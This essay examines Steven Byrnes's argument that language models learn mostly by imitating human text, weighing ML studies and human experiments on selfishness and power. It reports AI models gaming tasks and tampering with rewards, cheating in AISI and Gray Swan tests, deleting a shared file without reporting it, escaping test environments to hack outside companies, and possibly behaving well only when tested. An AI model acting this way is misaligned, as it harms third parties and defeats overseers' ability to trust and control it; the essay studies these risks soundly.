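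The same model writes text by picking one token after another according to these probabilities. It will therefore produce a narrator who hands in the wallet about seven times in ten, although nobody has rewarded it for honesty. If software carries out what the model writes, as in a programming assistant, the prediction becomes an action. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior." He thinks the brain has no such mechanism, and that people copy others only when something makes them want to.

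Human decency can carry over in the same way. When people in ordinary writing act kindly, they are seldom plotting to betray someone, so a model that continues a kind passage will usually continue it kindly. Human faults carry over too. Byrnes's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. He says it had no reinforcement training and was crazy in a very human way.

### What reinforcement adds

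Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers usually train further on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement. In one kind of reinforcement, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the ratings serve as its reward. In another, the model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical exercises or code with tests. It typically gets 1 point for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, however it got there. Byrnes worries most about this second kind because it favors any method that works.

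He still thinks it adds little compared with pretraining. To illustrate, he guesses how likely a model would be to correctly answer a difficult proof question at each stage. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each one doubles that chance.

| Stage | Byrnes's guess at the chance of success | Doublings added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
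| After reinforcement on ratings | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement on checkable answers | 30% | 5 |

These are guesses, and Byrnes calls the example somewhat made up. If they were right, pretraining would account for about 95 percent of the doublings, a little less than the 99 percent he usually attributes to imitation. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. An untrained model outputs random tokens, so many of the 156 doublings come from learning to produce English. If we start from a model that writes fluently and would find the proof one time in a million, the rest of pretraining adds 10 doublings and reinforcement adds 8.

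Real models provide better evidence. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement on checkable answers did better than their base models when each had one try, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a set of mathematical problems called Minerva, for example, a base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its reinforced version when both had 128 tries.

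For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 percent of its tries and another in 1 percent, and reinforcement changes those rates to 90 percent and zero. With one try at each problem, the reinforced model solves 45 percent of them on average and the base model 10.5 percent. With 256 tries at each, the base model solves 96 percent on average, while the reinforced model solves only half.

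Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model solved 25 and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The reinforced model also solved 25, with correct reasoning on 23.

Many tries help little, though, unless somebody can recognize the right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got better single answers out of base models without training them or giving them an answer key. In their method, the model writes part of a solution, then rewrites everything after a random point. The method tends to keep whichever version the model assigns a higher probability. On 500 competition problems, this raised one small model's score from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent that reinforcement achieved. The method required generating almost nine times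 as much text as ordinary use.

Karan and Du's method did better than reinforcement on programming problems, but this comparison is less informative because the reinforcement had used only mathematics. In one model, the reinforcement had lowered the programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent.

If base models can already reason this well, reinforcement must be teaching them something other than the individual steps. To find out what that is, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences in models' written reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that makes the base model take that step. They then generated text with the base model, using the reinforced model to determine when to trigger each pattern.

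On average, this hybrid closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the reinforced one on mathematical tests, with interventions on only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues used random patterns instead, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. Reinforcement seems to have mostly trained these models in when to use steps they could already carry out.

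This may not hold for the leading commercial models. The same method closed only 11 percent of the gap for models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger AI's written solutions. It closed about 20 percent for QwQ-32B, which had learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement. Large developers generally use both, so QwQ-32B may be the better guide to their models. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger AI taught a smaller model to solve problems its base model couldn't. Byrnes would attribute such gains to reinforcement if the stronger AI had learned its reasoning that way.

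Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement can do more than this if it goes on long enough. Their reinforced models solved some problems that the base models never solved, however many times they tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement can take a model beyond its base.

Byrnes is open to this but unconvinced. He notes that the graphs in *ProRL* stop at 256 tries, and he suggests another explanation. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it will never succeed. If reinforcement raises the success rate for each step to 95 percent, the chance of solving the problem becomes 36 percent, even though the base model could already take every step. This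 is plausible, but it means an ability can count as "already in the base model" even if nobody could ever have got the model to use it.

All three experiments that support Byrnes used models much weaker than today's best, as he acknowledges. A small amount of newer evidence also supports him. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that some recent base models can solve difficult tasks without seeing any examples, though infrequently. But developers now often include AI-written reasoning in the last part of pretraining, so some of a new base model's ability may come from the reinforcement learning used to train older models.

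### Small changes that matter

In a July 2026 discussion, Byrnes also argued that models get much less information from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a problem may yield only a single "right" or "wrong." He estimated that even if developers spent half their computing power on reinforcement learning, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information that goes into the model.

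One commenter objected that most of this information, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, is irrelevant to safety, and that a model's goals and general way of reasoning might take up very little information but matter far more. Byrnes largely agreed but pointed out that pretraining affects goals too. For example, a base model might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Once the model can use tools, a continuation like that becomes goal-directed behavior that still follows a human pattern.

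Another commenter asked why companies would spend perhaps a fifth of their computing power on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that the change is small but very valuable to them, since a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. His answer also makes the argument from information less reassuring, because a small change might also make a model much less kind.

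Byrnes also points out that people can still read most of the reasoning that models write before they answer. Reinforcement on final answers does nothing to keep this reasoning readable, so he would expect it to look much stranger if reinforcement had completely remade the models. A commenter replied that mathematicians also write up their discoveries in ordinary language, even when the thinking behind them was new and hard to put into words. Readable reasoning is therefore good evidence that reinforcement has not completely remade the models, but it is poor evidence against a smaller change in their goals.

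### Problems no human had solved

In 2026 AI solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial mapping has an inverse. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. The models couldn't have copied these solutions from human text, because no human had found them.

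Byrnes responded to such results in July, mainly with the unit distance conjecture in mind. He said mathematicians could understand the AI's solution quickly because it used concepts they already had, and he compared this to learning a stranger's name. By contrast, a teenager who wants to understand the most advanced number theory must spend years absorbing one new concept after another, and those concepts took mathematicians about 200 years to develop.

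He doesn't think it's absurd to ask that much of a single AI. The program AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human play. Language models instead learn from what people have already built, and reinforcement then changes them a little.

Most human breakthroughs would fail this demanding standard too, since they often come from rearranging familiar ideas around one small new one, as a commenter pointed out. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because it has plenty of human reasoning to imitate and answers that a program can check. Byrnes expects the models to do best where they have both.

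Still, the results count against a loose reading of his claim that copying can't take an AI far beyond what humans have done. He says these systems get most of their ability from imitation, and they have now solved problems that no human had managed to solve. He can still make the narrower claim that such systems couldn't go on inventing new fields, each building on the last, for centuries without human help, since solving a famous problem doesn't test that.

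### Cheating by language models

Byrnes expects language models to become more ruthless as developers use more reinforcement on results. He illustrates this with three pie charts. They have no numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that out of 100 responses from a base model, 50 are kind, one is kind only until there is a chance to betray, and 49 are rude or useless. Reinforcement on human ratings removes most of the 49. But raters can't tell the treacherous response from the kind ones, so the ratio stays at 1 to 50. Reinforcement on results then favors treachery wherever it gets better results.

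He compares this to an exchange rate, in which a model loses some decency for each gain in ability. Better training could reduce that loss, for instance by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether it could eliminate the loss entirely.

A few experiments have tested how a model's rewards affect its behavior. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They rewarded the model for its own score against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to betray. It also became more selfish in other tests, including one in which it chose how much money to share with a stranger.

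*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with hidden loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026), an August study by Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

A flawed reward can teach a language model bad behavior, and that behavior can spread to situations the reward never covered. This supports Byrnes's argument, but only for flawed rewards. Jiao and colleagues rewarded their model for exploiting a cooperative partner. If they had rewarded cooperation, it might have spread in the same way.

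Tests of finished models can show how often they cheat despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI had checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

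One exercise was impossible because of a mistake in its setup. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alarm. When the testers later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't assume they meant to deceive anyone.

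A newer set of tests found far larger differences. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that an agent can complete by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

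| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Reinforcement is now a standard part of training, yet the worst of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Two Google models differed by a factor of eight. The amount of reinforcement therefore can't be the only cause, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes, because developers seldom reveal how much they use. The models also differ in size, the quality of their training tasks and how hard their developers worked to stop them from cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

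The low rates for some models suggest that developers can train capable models that show little cheating. Byrnes would stress that some cheating may go undetected. A developer who penalizes every trick it catches may teach a model to work honestly or to choose tricks that nobody catches, and either would lower the measured rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes a low score more convincing, but a model might still behave well because it can tell it's being tested.

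Several models have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into the live systems of outside organizations. The exercise was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it online. In September, after learning of a fourth case, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at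 concealment in any of the four cases.

This looks like the single-minded pursuit of a goal that Byrnes predicts, but the false instructions make it hard to interpret. A human security tester who had been told the same thing might also have broken in, though we would expect a careful one to stop on realizing that the target was a real company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that only its most recent model had stopped for this reason without prompting. Anthropic also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. If anything, the difference between the models suggests that newer training had improved this kind of caution, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more reinforcement simply made models more ruthless.

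### Staying an imitator or learning without limit

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that language models offer no safe route to superintelligence. If they continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, he expects that they will never reach superintelligence and that someone will eventually build it by another method that learns from results. If developers find a way for language models to learn from results without limit, the models may reach superintelligence, but the decency they learned from human text will matter less and less. He considers the first outcome more likely.

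Byrnes's case for the limit depends on the claim that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. If a thousand people studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, for a month and kept diaries, he would expect a model trained on the diaries to learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions. But he wouldn't expect it to learn how people make sense of an unfamiliar subject well enough to invent a new field.

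One commenter replied that people can invent new fields, so such a model would be a poor imitation of a person, and a better imitation might invent them too. Another, who uses AI agents for research, suggested that developers could add the agents' discoveries to the text for the next round of pretraining. This would be slow and expensive, but it would let the models build on their own work. As with the AIs in Byrnes's sealed box, though, keeping whatever works would again mean learning from results.

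Suppose each round of such learning replaces 1 percent of the influences on a model's behavior. After 500 rounds, less than 1 percent of the original influence remains. If the new influence comes entirely from learning what works, almost nothing is left of what the model absorbed from human text. But developers could devote a fifth of every round to *character training*, which teaches a model to behave according to chosen values. Character training's share of the influence would then approach one fifth and stay there, however long the learning continued.

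The commenter who gave this approach a better than even chance of producing nice AIs had further reasons to think it could work. People interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and an AI might do the same. It could choose smaller goals that fit its values and notice when success at one goal went against the others. It could also check its own conduct before learning from it.

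Byrnes complains that people who expect language models to learn without limit seldom explain where the training data would come from. Character training has the same problem, because somebody has to judge what counts as good conduct. If the judges see only what the model does, they may teach it just to seem good. If the model judges itself, its values must already be good and must stay good through every update. Devoting a fixed share of training to character also doesn't guarantee that good character will outweigh other motives when a lot is at stake, just as the office assistant's mild dislike of deception gave way when the prize was large enough.

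None of this proves that the approach would fail. Developers already use imperfect judges, and at least one developer has produced a model that cheats in fewer than 1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. The commenter compared character training to human social instincts, which continue to influence people however much they learn. Byrnes agrees that the instincts do this, but in his account they also respond to what a person is thinking, while someone rating a model's answers sees only what the model writes and does.

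## How people act when selfishness would pay

Human social instincts should be easiest to see when someone could gain by being selfish and nobody would find out. Economists and psychologists have set up such situations, making selfish choices hard or impossible to trace to the person who made them.

### Lost wallets and private lies

In 2019 the economists Alain Cohn and Michel André Maréchal and two colleagues published an experiment on lost wallets in 40 countries. Their assistants handed staff at places such as banks and hotels a wallet they said they had found, and left. The team counted how many staff contacted the owner. According to the University of Michigan, 40 percent did so when the wallet held no money and 51 percent when it held a small sum. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. The team also tried a large sum in three countries, and 72 percent of staff there reported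 those wallets.

Someone who cared only about their own gain would be less likely to return a fuller wallet, since writing to the owner takes the same effort either way and there is more money to keep. The University of Zurich describes a survey in which many economists and members of the public wrongly expected fuller wallets to come back less often. Maréchal attributes the higher return rate to people not wanting to see themselves as thieves.

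Six in ten people did nothing about the wallet that had no cash to steal. Many of the 49 percent who didn't report a wallet with money may also have been lazy or forgetful, so we can't treat that figure as the share of thieves.

The assistant had seen the staff take the wallet, and a selfish employee might have worried that the owner of a full wallet would come looking for it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the assistant had visibly chosen not to keep the money, which may have prompted the staff to be honest too.

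In die-roll experiments, participants roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Nobody can know whether a particular person lied, but the group's reports show roughly how many did. Suppose only a six pays, and 200 out of 600 people claim to have rolled one. A fair die would give about 100 sixes, so about 100 of the 500 people who rolled something else, or 20 percent, must have lied.

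*The truth about lies* (2019) combines 565 experiments that used this design or one of three others, covering 44,050 choices. It aimed to resolve disagreements among earlier studies about who behaves dishonestly and when. Die-roll experiments can't show which individuals are ruthless, because an honest person who rolled a six and a liar who rolled a two both report a six.

### Giving money away

In a *dictator game*, experimenters give one person some money and let them share as much of it as they like with a second person, who has no say. Many people share, but the amount depends heavily on the setup. In experiments from the 1990s, average gifts fell by about half when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Gifts rise when the other person is less of a stranger. Charness and Gneezy found that the average gift rose from 18 to 27 percent of the money when they revealed family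 names. When Bohnet and Frey let givers identify the recipients and learn something about them, the average reached 52 percent.

Much of this generosity depends on who might be watching and who benefits. But about half of the giving remained, whereas a ruthless player who was sure of not being identified would have given nothing.

Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found that people in these experiments give substantially less when they can also take money from the other person. They were rechecking Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), which pooled the results of such experiments and found no significant effect from the option to take. Most of Engel's analysis held up. Some people who hand over a little money may do so because the experiment only lets them choose how generous to be.

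### Hurting a stranger for profit

Keeping money from someone is a mild kind of selfishness compared with hurting them for profit. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much people wanted to be paid to cause a stranger pain. Medical Xpress' *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014) describes the version with 80 pairs of adults. Each pair had a decider and a receiver, and neither knew who the other was. The team set the electric shocks to each person's pain threshold, so they hurt but were bearable.

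The decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. In half of them the decider would get the shocks, and in the other half the receiver would, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the team carried out one of the choices. Deciders knew that their choices would stay secret.

| Average price per shock | Shocks to oneself | Shocks to the stranger |
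|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one | 20p | 40p |
| Money demanded to add one | 30p | 50p |

Most people therefore valued a stranger's pain above their own. They also took longer over choices that affected the stranger.

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, describe such choices with a formula that makes the comparison with a ruthless agent exact. If the more painful option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its advantage to the decider is

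$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the decider puts on harm. The decider tends to choose the painful option when ΔV is above zero. If we measure money in pounds, a price of 50p per shock corresponds to a κ of one third, and a price of 30p to about 0.23. A ruthless decider's κ for the stranger would be zero, and such a person would take the extra money however many shocks it cost the receiver.

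However, any κ below one leaves some price at which the decider will hurt the stranger. On average, £10 was enough for 20 shocks.

People's concern for the stranger also varied with the situation. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 80 people and again found that they gave the stranger's pain more weight than their own when the money was a gain. When the money was a loss that people could reduce by accepting more shocks, they chose the painful option more often, but still gave the stranger's pain about as much weight as their own. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which people were less willing to suffer pain for someone else's benefit than for their own.

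People seem less generous when no profit is involved. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, people divided shocks between themselves and someone else, and only 15 of 47 took more than half the shocks themselves, whereas over half of the people in the study by Crockett and colleagues put the stranger's pain first. One suggested explanation is that people especially dislike profiting from another person's pain.

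People's concern for others also falls quickly with social distance. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for another person, and the worse option was their own as often as it was the other person's. They gave the pain to the person closest to them 40 percent of the time, to the fifth closest 50 percent of the time, and to the 45th closest 57 percent of the time. So they put those closest to them first and slightly favored themselves over a distant acquaintance, which is selfish but far from indifferent to the other person's pain.

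The deciders who had paid to spare strangers pain gave only 20 percent of their winnings to charity on average. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version of the experiment with imaginary shocks and money. People chose the less harmful option in 46 percent of trials when a stranger would get the shocks and in 37 percent when they would get the shocks themselves. They were again more reluctant to hurt the stranger, but in just over half the trials they still chose to give the stranger more shocks in return for more money.

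All these people knew they were taking part in research, and the deciders in Crockett's study could gain at most £20 from a choice. The experiments show that most people put some weight on a stranger's pain, but not what they would do if they could gain a fortune or control of a country.

### What power does

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them, or because people who were already ruthless sought it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), separated these explanations by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, they appointed 162 students at a Swiss business school as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how much they and their one or three followers in the same room would earn.

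By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points while the follower lost 180. Leaders with three followers had similar choices, with the losses spread among the three. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader made one of the selfish choices, which also reduced the group's total earnings.

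| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Even the least powerful leaders behaved selfishly quite often. Bendahan and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because nobody had told the leaders what others expected of them.

The second experiment added such expectations. Before anyone became a leader, participants said what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent the more equal split and 3 percent the selfish option. The team told everybody the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. The team gave 72 of them two extra followers in the second stage and a much more profitable selfish option in the third.

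Bendahan and colleagues then looked at the leaders who had rejected the selfish option in the poll. In the last two stages, 47 percent of those with little power never chose that option, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose gradually, from 20 percent to 25 and then 39 percent, while for low-power leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Leaders who scored high on a personality measure of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but power affected them just as much. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) cites this result in arguing that not all people misuse power.

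Bendahan and colleagues think breaking a norm bothers people less when they have power. But power also changed how much the leaders could win and how much each follower lost, which could also explain the result. With three followers, a leader could gain the same 50 points while taking only 20 from each person instead of 60. The fourth option tripled the gain to 150 points. A leader who needs more than 100 points to outweigh the guilt of any selfish choice would turn down 50 and accept 150, even if power hadn't changed how they felt about breaking the norm.

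The two readings lead to much the same advice about whom to trust with power, but they differ more for an AI designer. If power weakens concern for others, a designer might be able to build an agent that power doesn't affect this way. If the concern stays the same but a bigger gain outweighs it, as with the office assistant, the designer has to make that concern strong enough from the start.

These leaders were about 21 years old, and those in the second experiment earned $59 on average. Taking points from anonymous classmates in a game is also much less serious than most of what people fear from a tyrant. But the experiments gave power to people who hadn't sought it, which has almost never happened in history.

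### Rulers with few checks

A commenter on Byrnes's February 2026 post about ruthless superintelligence proposed that if planning makes agents ruthless, we should expect humans to be ruthless too, and should keep them from gaining too much power. Byrnes found this a very weird way to reason. He replied that we can watch what people do, so we shouldn't infer it from one fact about the brain and ignore everything else we know. To find out whether absolute power corrupts absolutely, he would start with the historical record of people who had it, though he didn't say what he thinks that record shows.

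Counting cruel rulers wouldn't tell us how an ordinary person would behave with the same power. Ruthless people may be more likely to seek a throne and to keep it, and chroniclers may have had more to write about a massacre than about a quiet reign. Some of the cruelty may also have come from fear, because even the most powerful rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could turn on them.

Another commenter saw ruthlessness through most of history, and thought that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless when they can get away with it, for instance when they hold a lot of power. But this commenter was fairly hopeful about what such people would do with an obedient superintelligence, because they could be good to everyone while giving up almost nothing, and so would only need to want to help slightly more than they wanted to harm. The commenter added that no human has ever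 been in that position, since even the most powerful have had to worry about losing their power and about dying. A third commenter trusted today's powerful people so little that they would prefer an AI that turned everyone into paperclips to one that obeyed those people.

The hopeful argument fits part of the evidence. Someone who gives up 40p to spare a stranger a shock would surely give up a hundredth of a penny. But power can also raise what a person could gain by doing harm, as it did for the leaders with a fourth option. People also don't always think they owe others a small sacrifice. In the leaders' poll, only 16 percent said that a responsible leader should give up 10 points so that a follower could have 20 more.

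Most people, then, are not ruthless in the sense that matters for Byrnes's argument. They give some weight to strangers' interests even when they could safely ignore them, and his theory has to explain why. The evidence gives much less reason to think that people would still care about strangers however much they could gain by being selfish. An AI that cared about people as much as the average student in these experiments might be a good colleague, but nobody has measured whether such concern would last in an agent that no one can stop.

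## Explanations of why most people are not ruthless

Byrnes attributes people's concern for strangers to social reward, which he thinks evolution built into people and programmers have not yet built into machines. Others attribute human decency to learning, culture or reason. If any of them is right, an AI might become decent without anyone designing it to be.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

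In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides social reward into four kinds. Suppose Alice is paying attention to Zoe:

| | Zoe is thinking about something else | Zoe is thinking about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sees Zoe as a friend | Sympathy Reward: Alice wants Zoe to be happy | Approval Reward: Alice wants Zoe to think well of her |
| Alice sees Zoe as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: Alice wants Zoe to suffer | Provocation Reward: Alice wants to pick a fight |

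Byrnes thinks the two rewards for friends, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, explain most human decency. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant for Alice to believe that her friend Zoe is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering. This gives Alice a reason to help, but also a reason to look away, or to persuade herself that Zoe is fine or deserves it. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. Part of his explanation is that Approval Reward makes people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

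Sympathy Reward wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that an agent with only this reward would ruthlessly pursue other people's pleasure, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He says Approval Reward is what makes people respect what others want for themselves.

Approval Reward is strongest when Alice and Zoe are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased, Alice feels good. But Alice also gets a weaker reward from imagining what Zoe would think of her. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and says the resulting feeling is sometimes called pride. When someone he respected praised one of his posts, he immediately wanted to reread it, and decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.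 A reader pointed out that Adam Smith had a similar idea in the 18th century. Smith thought people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them.

What people take pride in depends on whom they admire. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Approval Reward can make people honest and helpful, but it can also make them flatter the powerful, dodge blame and fight over credit.

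It would also give people the motive, conscious or not, that Byrnes thinks they need to copy one another. In his example from *Foom & Doom 2*, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. A language model, by contrast, learns in pretraining to continue the writing of either person.

### How a thought can bring a reward

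In Byrnes's account, the innate drives sit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain no concept of a friend or a lie. He uses the example of a spider to explain how these drives could still respond to thoughts. The brainstem has a crude innate detector for skittering things, but it can't detect a spider behind your back. Another part of the brain learns to predict when the detector will fire. Then just believing a spider is near can trigger alarm. Without this learned prediction, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, and would learn to treat that as a solution.

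*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a similar mechanism for other people's feelings. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact. When one of them fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, for a fraction of a second. Any feeling it represents in that moment is therefore one it associates with the other person. Circuits that have learned to recognize the brain's own pleasure then signal whether the other person seems pleased. Very roughly, the reward that follows is

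$$r = a \times f \times v$$

where *v* is how pleased the other person seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is the jolt of alertness that comes with an important encounter. Suppose Alice's boss and her neighbor are both friends, with *f* at 1, and both seem equally pleased, with *v* at 2. If *a* is 3 for the boss and 1 for the neighbor, the boss's pleasure brings her a reward of 6 and the neighbor's only 2.

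Byrnes thinks this one circuit produces both kinds of reward for friends. It responds especially strongly to eye contact and to being spoken to, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. The brain therefore learns to value both other people's happiness and being liked.

This circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes calls this part of his proposal "much more new and speculative" than the rest, and says scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats, but only ones they were friendly with. He accepts that something simpler could explain the result, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

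A commenter on *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting to defeat his side. Byrnes has suggested in another discussion that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because rapid switching could explain almost any mixture of feelings.

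### Paying a robot to obey

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, his essay of December 2025, Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would want him to notice it following the rules and would break them when he wasn't looking, rather than come to take pride in following them.

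By contrast, Approval Reward doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The office assistant lost its dislike of deception after using the recorded smile three times, because its rewards never supported that dislike. If the thought of deceiving its supervisor had itself brought a penalty as large as the dislike, the critic would have had no error to correct.

Byrnes says that Approval Reward makes people reluctant, though perhaps only slightly, to break a norm even when nobody will find out. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even though you know the spider can't get out. His account fits the dictator games, in which anonymity reduced giving but didn't end it.

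This reluctance might not survive in an agent that nobody could ever catch. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI might find being caught too implausible to worry about. But Byrnes notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't much mind, and that he readily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his image of himself as honest. People can also try to live up to the example of a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone. He thinks motives like these could survive in an extremely powerful agent, but only if it acquires them in the right way.

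One reader described such pride going wrong after they deliberately replaced their imagined judge with a fictional character. They began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves. This is only one anecdote, but an AI that could rewrite its own code might be able to do the same more thoroughly.

### Pride in the first step of a plan

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble explaining why an 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. Even if a reward lost only 0.1 percent of its value for each day of delay, a reward 15 years away would count for 0.4 percent of its full value. Byrnes adds a more basic problem. The student has never been a doctor, so she has no past reward from it to learn from. He concludes that something must be rewarding her now, and that in cases like this it is almost always Approval Reward. She feels proud of being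 someone who is going to be a doctor.

He says the same of someone saving to buy a car in three months. Going without things is unpleasant, but the pride is stronger, especially if the saver keeps telling friends how the plan is going.

One commenter objected that a concept broad enough to cover saving for a car could explain almost anything, and couldn't see what it predicted. This is a good objection, because imagining driving the car can also motivate a planning agent to save. Byrnes accepts that people do some things this way, such as driving to a restaurant because they want the meal. Researchers could compare the explanations by testing whether people save less when they keep the plan secret and expect their friends to make fun of it. Even then, Byrnes could say that a secret saver was imagining somebody's admiration.

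If he is right about pride, it would explain why people accept changes in their goals that a standard planning agent has reason to resist. People mostly want desires that their friends and heroes would admire. Many people admire those who grow and change their minds, so someone can give up an old ambition and be glad of it. But people also want to impress particular people in the future, which gives them an ordinary reason to protect their goals.

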